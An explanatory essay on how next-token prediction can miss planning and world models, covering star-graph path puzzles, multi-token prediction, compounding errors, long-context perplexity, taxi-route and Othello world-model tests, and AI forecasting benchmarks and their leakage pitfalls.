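The difficulty comes from teacher forcing, the standard way to train a language model. Before each prediction, the model receives the correct answer up to that point, even if it would have written something different. After "7, 9", it can find the next point, 1, by looking up the arrow that starts at 9, and the point after that by looking up the arrow that starts at 1. Only the first step, the choice between 3 and 9, depends on the goal.

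Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the shortcut, the later steps have almost no loss left, so it learns nothing more from them. It then has to learn the first step without their help. To predict that step, it must trace the whole arm backwards internally, and the prediction improves only if every part of the trace is right. If the trace has five steps with ten possible operations each, one combination out of 100,000 works and the rest do equally badly, so training has no slope to follow.

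Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the shares of correct paths for GPT-2 Large, which had already been through pretraining:

| Arms | Points on the path | Chance | Standard training | Answer hidden | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
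| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

Standard training was no better than picking an arm at random. A small transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, which has a different architecture, did no better.

Two further experiments support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was the graph with 20 arms, which some models couldn't fit in training. The researchers also trained GPT-2 Large on the first step alone, and its accuracy stayed at chance. So the first step is hard to learn by itself, and the shortcut leaves the model with nothing else to learn from.

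In the "answer hidden" experiments, dummy tokens replaced the earlier part of the answer during training, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph. This method, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call teacherless training, removes the shortcut. GPT-2 Large learned the points nearest the goal first, as if tracing the arm backwards. But the task is harder to learn this way. The small transformer solved only the simplest graph, and Mamba solved none.

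Reversing the answer keeps teacher forcing but makes every step a simple lookup. The high scores in that column show that the models could learn the backward solution.

A loss figure could easily hide the failure. On a path of 20 points with two arms, a model that guesses the first step and gets the other 18 right has an average loss of

ln 2 / 19 = 0.036

which looks excellent, although half its paths go the wrong way from the start. This doesn't contradict Cao and Vempala's theorem, which assumes that the loss has reached its minimum. The minimum here is zero, and training didn't get there.

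Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction has the same problem. In their example, Bob betrays his friend Alex and later reveals that he was a double agent. The writer planned the explanation before writing the betrayal. But a model in training receives the betrayal first and can use it to predict the explanation, so it might never learn to plan a betrayal with its explanation in mind. Its own stories would then contain arbitrary twists with contrived explanations. They offer this as a conjecture and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

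### How far the puzzle generalises

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that we can learn little about next-token prediction in general from the puzzle, because small changes make it learnable with standard methods. One change is to randomly hide or replace some of the earlier answer tokens during training. Another keeps the answer the same but lists each arm's arrows in order, still mixed with those of other arms.

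Frydenlund's explanation is that the original puzzle gives the model no easier version to learn from. If the training program hides only the last two points before a prediction, the model has to trace only part of the arm, which prepares it to trace the whole arm. On this account, the shortcut matters less than the lack of intermediate steps.

Fiction probably has such intermediate steps. A writer may set up a joke one sentence in advance or explain a clue on the next page, and a model could learn from these before it faces a twist that takes ten chapters to set up. That makes the conjecture about stories less convincing. But Frydenlund's remedies worked less well as the graphs grew, and the largest had only five arms or 15 points on a path. The remedies show that a model can learn the puzzle with teacher forcing, but they don't show that long-range planning is easy.

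Nagarajan also helped find an exception, reported in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used one large star instead of a new small one for each question. During training, the model learned every arrow separately, in both directions, and the first steps towards three quarters of the goals. They then asked it for the first step towards each remaining goal. Accuracy was as high as 100% on stars with up to 50,000 points, even when training included no later steps of any path.

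The models had placed points on the same arm close together in their internal representations, in a sort of implicit map. They could then find the first step by comparing the goal with the start's neighbours. This arrangement appeared even when the team trained a model on single arrows only. Next-token training can therefore combine scattered local facts into a larger structure. But a model can do this gradually only for facts that stay the same throughout training, like those of geography. The plot of a new story is more like the original puzzle, where the whole graph is new each time.

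A reasoning model can solve puzzles more simply by writing the path backwards before it gives the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan recommend this kind of training but point out that it is less clear what the intermediate steps would be for a story.

### Predicting several tokens ahead

Multi-token prediction is a less drastic relative of teacherless training. The model still receives the real text so far, but it has several output layers, or heads, which predict the next token, the one after it and so on. With k heads, the loss at position t is

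−(1/k) × [ln p₁(xₜ₊₁) + ln p₂(xₜ₊₂) + … + lnpₖ(xₜ₊ₖ)]

where every head's probabilities depend only on the text up to t. When the finished model writes, it can use the first head alone. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was trained with a version of this method.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that a second head was enough to solve stars with two arms and five points per path. With half a million training examples, accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. To test whether the second head helped only by removing the shortcut, the team also tried graphs that branch at every point, where looking up the next arrow isn't enough. Ordinary training did improve with more data on these graphs, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings.

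The gains on two other puzzles differed widely. In Countdown, which asks for a way to combine given numbers into a target, accuracy rose from 60.3% with one head to 64.9% with seven. In 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, it rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

For a small transformer with two layers and paths of three points, the team proved why a second head helps. That head predicts the goal, which is already in the prompt, so the first layer quickly learns to find it there. The second layer can then look up the arrow that points to the goal and recover the middle point. With a single head, the signals for the two layers are mixed, and the model doesn't learn to work backward from the goal.

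Larger stars have given less consistent results. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token prediction with four heads failed on stars with five arms and paths of length five. A model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens got every path right. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) reports that GPT-2 Large solved several star graphs when fine-tuned with another variant of multi-token prediction.

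The benefit was smaller in Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), ordinary training reached 77.9% with the most training data, the simplest two-token version reached 79.3%, and the best two-token model reached 85.7%.

Training a model to predict tokens further ahead may also worsen its prediction of the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compared several methods that do this and found that they worsened next-token prediction consistently and significantly. A developer who chose training methods by next-token loss alone could therefore reject one that improves planning.

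Another approach changes the training data and needs no extra heads. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts information from later in the text, such as a later point on the path, into the training text as explicit goals. The model learns to write a goal before it starts on the path. This helped it solve stars with two arms and paths of length ten, including when it had to generate its own goals.

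### Errors that compound

A better-known argument against next-token prediction is about writing rather than training. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that language models are doomed to drift away from correct answers because they build on their own mistakes. If each token has an independent probability e of being wrong, the probability that n tokens are all right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of making no errors is 37% over 100 tokens and 0.004% over 1,000. People raise the same worry about agents that take hundreds of steps.

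Bachmann and Nagarajan show that this is a different problem from the one in their puzzle. Once they supplied the correct first step, their small transformer followed paths of up to 40 points almost without error. Without that help, it went wrong at the first step, before errors could accumulate. By contrast, a model with a small error rate at every step may have learned a good plan, and a program that checks the model's work and backtracks could correct its errors. LeCun assumes in his formula that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor, but training failed to produce one in the puzzle.

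The formula also assumes that every token matters equally and that errors are independent. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject both assumptions. They divide a text into k key tokens, such as facts and logical connections, and n − k others that grammar and the surrounding words mostly determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and errors elsewhere are negligible. The text then has an 82% chance of being correct.

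The result depends on how k grows with length. Arbuzov and colleagues expect it to grow more slowly than the text, or to stop growing, because a long argument may rest on a limited number of decisions. But their main estimate is that key tokens make up about 9% of the text. If that share stays constant, 1,000 tokens contain 90 key tokens and the probability is 40%, while at 10,000 tokens it is about 0.01%. The decay is slower than LeCun's but still exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

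Dropping independence can make matters worse as well as better. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which earlier errors, still present in the text, raise the probability of new ones. If a step fails with probability q when everything before it is correct, and c measures the influence of earlier errors, step t fails with probability of about

q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

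With q = 1% and c = 0.01, the failure rate is 2.7% by step 100. These numbers only illustrate the formula. It is qualitative, and its paper doesn't fit it to data.

An early error does less harm if the model can repair it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) stresses that a model cannot take back a token it has written. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that a model can still write "that's wrong" and start again, which is often good enough when only the final answer counts. They also cite a study in which taking the most common of several answers raised scores on school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. This works because wrong attempts tend to go wrong in different ways. Both methods help less with a novel, because the faulty page stays in the book and there is no single answer to vote on.

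Cao and Vempala present their theorem as an answer to accumulating errors, because the model's size doesn't depend on the document's length. But each of their tests starts from a real document and examines only the next k tokens, so the theorem covers at most k tokens of the model's own writing at a time. To cover a novel of 100,000 tokens, k would have to be 100,000.

### Tokens that depend on distant text

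The 9% in Arbuzov's calculation goes back to *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which attributes perplexity's failure to show how well models use long texts to averaging. An earlier paper, *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, found that a low perplexity may reflect only a model's grasp of nearby text.

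A made-up example shows the problem. Suppose 5% of the tokens in a report depend on something many pages earlier.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to each distant-dependent token | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average loss on all other tokens | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| Average loss on the whole report | 1.460 | 1.448 |

Model B has the lower loss because it is slightly better at ordinary words, but it is much worse at using the earlier pages.

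Fang and colleagues find the relevant tokens by predicting each one twice, once with the full text before it and once with only the last K tokens (4,096 in their main experiments). The gain from the distant text is

ln p(token | full text) − ln p(token | last K tokens)

They count a token as key if it meets two conditions. Its gain must be above 2, meaning the full text makes the token at least 7.4 times as likely, and its probability with the full text must be above about 0.135. The second condition removes tokens that stay hard to predict even with the full text. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain above 2.

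The team checked this method on LongEval, a test in which a model must find a number in a long list. Most of the expected answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number depends on the list. Together, the two conditions separated the number from the rest of the answer with 98.2% accuracy.

Their measure, LongPPL, is ordinary perplexity computed only on the key tokens. In the example above, it would be 2 for model A and 5 for model B. They computed it for a range of models on 50 government reports, with the key tokens always chosen by one large model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. They then calculated its correlation with scores on three benchmarks of long-text ability. A correlation of −1 would again be ideal.

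| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

Prediction scores can thus be very informative about long texts when averaged over the right tokens, but the result is sensitive to how those tokens are chosen. When the team gave tokens gradually increasing weights instead of either including or excluding each one, the correlations weakened to between −0.17 and −0.43.

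*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) supports the view that averaging can hide confident mistakes. It proves that a model can make them on a text while its average loss is arbitrarily close to zero. It also finds that perplexity itself tends to favour less confident models, especially on long texts. Choosing better tokens would not remove that bias.

LongPPL is also specialised for long texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried it on short chains of reasoning, where there is little distant text to use. Its rank correlation with the outcome was about 0.6, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. Even on long texts, LongPPL can miss a connection that the model choosing the key tokens doesn't detect. Like ordinary loss, it doesn't test whether pages written by the model being evaluated would be consistent with one another.

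The same idea can be used in training. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, suggest that models struggle with long texts partly because training gives every token the same weight. Fang and colleagues tried a loss that gives a token up to five times the normal weight if distant text makes it more likely. After 200 steps of extra training on books, Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, scored 46% on LongEval with this loss and 24% with the ordinary one. On LongBench, which has more realistic tasks such as summarising documents, the improvement was smaller, from 26.9 to 28.2.

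Predicting each token twice adds about 80% to the compute needed for training. In *Beyond Length*, Deng et al. (2026) instead leave the loss unchanged and select training texts in which distant context matters. With these texts, they extended Llama-3-8B from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of context, and they report substantial gains on LongBench and RULER.

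## A taxi-route model that predicts turns without a correct map

A model can predict almost every next step correctly and still imply contradictory things about the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this with models that predict the turns of taxi trips in Manhattan. They asked whether such a model has an implicit world model, a consistent picture of its surroundings learned from prediction alone. For a taxi, this would be the street map.

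### The training data and the usual scores

Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and generated the routes between them on a map with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. They trained the models on these routes without giving them the map. Each training sequence lists the start, the destination and the compass direction of every move, such as "N, NE, E", followed by an end-of-trip marker.

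The researchers made three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks through the streets. They then trained new transformers on each set, with up to 1.5 billion weights.

All three models look excellent by the usual scores. Their most probable next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, meaning a street led that way. On new pairs of start and destination, 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. The team also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the taxi's current junction from a model's internal numbers, and it was right at least 91% of the time.

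### Two tests of the map

Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter tests. To illustrate them, suppose a map has three junctions, A, B and C. A one-way street runs east from A through B to C, and a one-way road leads north out of C and loops back to A. The only legal turn is east (E) at A and B, and north (N) at C.

The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after routes that end at the same place. Starting from A, the routes "E" and "E, E, N, E" both end at B, but the second goes once around the loop first. Suppose a model gives E a probability of 100% after the short route, but gives E 95% and N 5% after the long one. The test counts a continuation as allowed if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. This model therefore allows N only after the long route, so it fails the test. Its next-turn score is still perfect, because its most probable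 turn is E after both routes.

The distinction test checks whether a model tells different places apart. From A, the route "E" ends at B and "E, E, N" ends back at A. The next legal turn is E from both places, but "E, E" is possible only from A. A model that treats A and B as the same place gets the next turn right but fails the test, because it allows the same continuations after both routes.

On such a small map, this confusion would soon cause a wrong turn at C. But suppose the street had 100 junctions, with the road north only at the last one. A model that always predicts E would be right at 99% of the junctions without tracking the taxi's position at all. Vafa and colleagues give a similar example, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

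The team proves that a model recovers the map if, after every possible route, it allows all the legal turns and no others. The usual score is a much weaker test because it checks only the model's most probable turn, and a model can score well despite rare errors.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction: real differences found | Distinction: reported differences that are real |
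|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Altered street lengths | about 100% | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

The next-turn score doesn't distinguish between these models. The model trained on random walks can tell places apart almost perfectly, but it treats two routes to the same place differently about half the time.

### Impossible streets and forced detours

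To visualise the errors, the researchers reconstructed a map from routes that the random-walk model generated for 6,400 pairs of starting points and destinations. They kept every junction in its real position and added a false street only if a route couldn't fit the map otherwise. The reconstructed map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need bridges to cross others.

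Even a few mistakes could make such an algorithm draw false streets. To test for this, the team added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate and reconstructed a map from them. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan than the one from the model's routes, so the model's mistakes were not just random.

The detour experiment tested whether this matters for finding the way. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's turn with a random legal one. They always left a valid way to reach the destination. These are the shares of routes that were valid:

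| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Shortest paths | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

With a 1% chance of a forced turn at each step, a route of 35 turns has about a 30% chance (1 − 0.99³⁵) of including at least one. If that is a typical length, the drop at 1% means that the model trained on shortest paths failed on nearly every route with even a single detour.

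The model trained on shortest paths had no chance to learn how to recover from a wrong turn, because shortest paths contain none and teacher forcing always had the model continue from a correct route. Random walks include many roundabout routes, but even the model trained on them produced valid routes only 51% of the time when the researchers forced its lowest-probability turn with a 75% chance at each step.

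### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Training a model to predict can also fail to give it an understanding that carries over to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its squared error in predicting the planets' next positions was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming they stood still.

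The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. In Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Given the correct forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The team repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One of them was

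F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

in which distance doesn't appear at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

That comparison may be unfair, since a planet's mass barely affects its own orbit and the transformer saw only positions. The researchers partly corrected for this by including two correct force values from every test orbit in the extra training. The model also failed on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion gives more information about both.

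Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the model received its data. The orbit study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two arbitrary words at the start of training. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the model learned to cope with its own small errors.

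What the model learned then depended on how many earlier positions it could use. A model that could use 100 represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's description of orbits, while one that could use only two represented the force almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues found this by probing the models' internal numbers, so it is unclear whether the two-position model would do well on the force task in the orbit study.

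The model with the longer history predicted future positions more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two by prediction error would have picked the one with the weaker representation of force. Its representation of the orbits was less suited to the new question, though not wrong, since planets do move in near-ellipses.

### Boards inside Othello models

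The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip each other's discs. Othello is simpler than chess but has far too many possible games to memorise. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used a small GPT model trained only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could recover the state of the board from the model's internal numbers, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that even a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, was enough. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and matched their internal features to the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

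Results from Othello support part of this. Vafa and colleagues applied the two tests from the taxi experiment to models trained on different sets of games. Championship games, like shortest routes, cover only a small part of what is possible. The model trained on them did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves, while a model trained on synthetic games did well on both tests.

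The later orbit study also tested models on Othello. After extra training to draw the board, a model often produced a board with some discs wrong but exactly the right set of legal moves. It had learned enough of the board to predict the next move, which is all its original training rewarded. This partial knowledge still helped when Vafa and colleagues adapted a transformer to say which colour had more discs. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network without training on Othello games.

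### A faithful map in the random-walk model

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas replied directly to the taxi experiment in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the model trained on random walks and found an accurate map of Manhattan inside it. For each junction, they averaged the model's internal numbers over the moments when the taxi was there. The resulting patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of junctions.

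The model also used these patterns. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, the researchers replaced the pattern for its real junction with that of another junction, also one turn away but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that would have been right from the other junction. Inserting the pattern of a random junction had this effect only 8% of the time.

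According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model makes illegal turns because it loses its place on the map. Its patterns for thousands of junctions overlap in a small part of its internal space. When the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for another junction can replace it, and the model picks a turn that would be legal at that other junction. Junctions with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so most of these mix-ups still produce legal turns. Illegal turns mainly occur late in long trips when the destination is still far away, which almost never happens in the training data.

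This would explain why the reconstructed map looked so bad, since a route that is legal from the wrong junction can fit the real map only if a false street is added. It also changes how to interpret the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the model had registered that both routes ended at the same junction.

When the researchers strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of fully legal trips rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This removed about two thirds of the illegal trips but only a quarter of the failures with detours. Losing track of the position causes some of the model's errors, though this experiment doesn't show that it is the only cause.

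Only one of the three models had a good map, although all three had nearly perfect next-turn scores. In the reply, the same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of junctions in one of the models trained on shortest paths and 17.1% in the other.

Longer training helps too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports on models trained on the random walks six times instead of once. With a 75% chance of a random detour at each step, an ordinary transformer produced valid routes 85% of the time, up from 74% in the original experiment. Also training the model to predict its own next internal state raised this to 95%. Across four training methods, every model scored 100% on next turns, while the compression scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.71.

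### Relevance to frontier systems

The taxi models learned a single task from a single kind of sequence. A frontier model has learned about cities from many kinds of data, can write out its reasoning, and can often look up a map or run a route-finding program, so the failure rates above are almost no evidence of how well it would navigate Manhattan. But it is mathematically possible for a model of any size to predict the next step almost perfectly and still have a badly inconsistent picture of the world.

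The effect of training data may also carry over to larger models. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained Gemma 2, a general language model with 9 billion weights, to solve planning puzzles such as stacking blocks. Training on random walks again generally produced a better world model than training on optimal plans. Some models also represented whether an action was valid even when their output probabilities failed to separate valid actions from invalid ones. Testing only the outputs can therefore underestimate what a larger model has learned, as it did with the taxi model.

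Tests show that large general models can also solve a task without being consistent. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle with three people. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible (its compression score was 21%).

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested models on an invented map whose places were named with arbitrary words. The prompt listed the places visited on a random walk, then gave examples of a rule, such as "move two places down", which the model had to apply to a new place. Open-weight models represented the grid internally but mostly failed to use that representation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which can reason before they answer, had some success when the places lay on a line,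 but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt listed every place's coordinates, so they could apply the rule but lacked a usable map when given only the walk.

The closest successor to the orbit study lets models run their own experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) placed eleven models in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. To pass a world, a model had to predict the paths of new particles and explain the law correctly. As of May 2026, the best models passed about half the worlds and consistently failed those with hidden structure, such as invisible particles. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, and it gained less from additional experiments.

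Prior knowledge makes these results harder to interpret, since a large model may have memorized Newton's law without being able to infer it from data. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that models often reproduce known laws from memory but struggle to discover new ones. The models also propose better laws than the ones they choose, so some of their failures come from poor selection.

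## Forecasting systems and contradictory forecasts

An AI forecaster gives probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, such as a central bank's next decision. Each forecast is later scored against the outcome, much as a language model's prediction is scored against the actual next token. But the outcome of an event such as an election may not be known for years, unlike the next token of a document, which is available at once. Forecasts of related events can also contradict one another, as the taxi model's routes did.

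### Tests on open questions

A forecasting question resolves when its outcome becomes clear. The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to collect its answers before the question resolves and score them afterwards. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that does this. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on or estimate the same events. A program uses databases to generate the other half, such as whether a share price will rise.

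The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters beat every model in 2024. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. It projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

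AI systems may have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on the platform questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

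Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in this comparison had last taken part in 2024. The AI systems answered different, later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical correction for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this correction becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

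It is also unclear how much the systems add to the information they receive. On platform questions, ForecastBench shows participants the market's price from ten days before the deadline. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who simply submitted this price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's 100-point index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The benchmark's own basic models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 earned by always answering 50%.

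Metaculus avoids this problem in its bot tournaments by hiding the human forecasts. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions as the bots. The table shows the bot team's average score against the professionals. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
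| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer difference was far from significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, which people and bots enter together, on 20 August, and that two other bots were in the top five. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general models are about six months behind.

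These results are close to parity, but a tie on a small number of questions is weak evidence that two forecasters are equally good. Metaculus compared the teams on only 99 questions in the spring. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.6. The first forecaster's Brier score is lower by 0.07 if the event happens but higher by 0.13 if it doesn't. The average advantage is

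0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

with a standard deviation of 0.09. An evaluator would need about 660 independent questions like this to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm.

### Training on resolved questions

Resolved questions can also serve as training data for reinforcement learning. The model reasons about a question as if the outcome were still unknown and states a probability p, and the program then reveals the outcome y and pays a reward such as

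r = 1 − (p − y)²

This is one minus the Brier score, so on average honest probabilities earn the most.

Turtel and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model this way and tested it on 1,265 Polymarket questions:

| Forecaster | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Model before training | about 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | about 0.202 |
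| Trained on about 10,000 questions | 0.199 |
| Trained on about 100,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 |

The best version closed about 40% of the gap between the untrained model and the market. Part of that gain came from combining seven forecasts. Another part may have come from better formatting, because an answer without a readable probability counted as 50%.

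Later projects train agents that look for evidence themselves. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) rewards an agent for its final forecast, so the agent also learns what to search for. Its training set has 2,113 questions and excludes any whose market probability was already below 10% or above 90%, because the crowd had more or less settled them. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses live events, so the answers can't be in the training data. The researchers trained an agent for eight consecutive days, tested each day's version on the same 500 questions and found that its forecasts improved.

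These datasets are tiny by the standards of pretraining, where two 1,000-token passages provide about as many grades as *Do Your Own Research*'s entire training set. The grades are also noisy, since a forecast of 70% can be exactly right and still earn a low reward when the event doesn't happen. Small models may still benefit a lot. Lightning Rod, an AI forecasting company, reports in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) that its model performs close to superforecasters and runs on a single chip, though this is the company's own assessment.

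### Leaked answers and other traps

Waiting for new outcomes is slow, so researchers often backtest, which means asking a model about past events while trying to hide what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this goes wrong.

A backtest can include only questions that have already resolved, and this can give away the answer. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest in 2025 can include this question only because she had already died. A model that knows the date of the test can deduce the answer without forecasting. In one dataset, at least 3.8% of questions had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

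Questions written from old news articles have a related bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

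Search engines can also leak information from after a cutoff date. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although few people connected the date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One result had the wrong date. Another was old, but the search engine probably returned it because later events had made it relevant. Filtering out misdated pages would not fix the second problem.

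A model may also remember the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement by the US central bank and predicts higher inflation. The model may have inferred this from the statement, or it may have trained on later articles about the inflation. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leaks through the model's inputs from such knowledge, which is in the weights and remains even after the inputs are cleaned.

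The knowledge cutoff dates that developers publish for their models are approximate. GPT-4o responded that its cutoff was October 2023 and that it had no information about any meeting that year between the American and Chinese presidents. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They admit that this might have been a guess, since the press had discussed a possible meeting in October.

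A few leaked answers can account for a small lead in Brier score. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses an earlier claim of parity, based on a Brier score of 0.108 for an AI system and 0.111 for superforecasters on questions that had already resolved. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, but one forecast can involve many searches, so the share of affected questions could be larger. If the system had seen leaked answers to 3% of the questions and scored 0 on them instead of its usual 0.11, its average would have fallen by 0.0033, slightly more than the reported lead.

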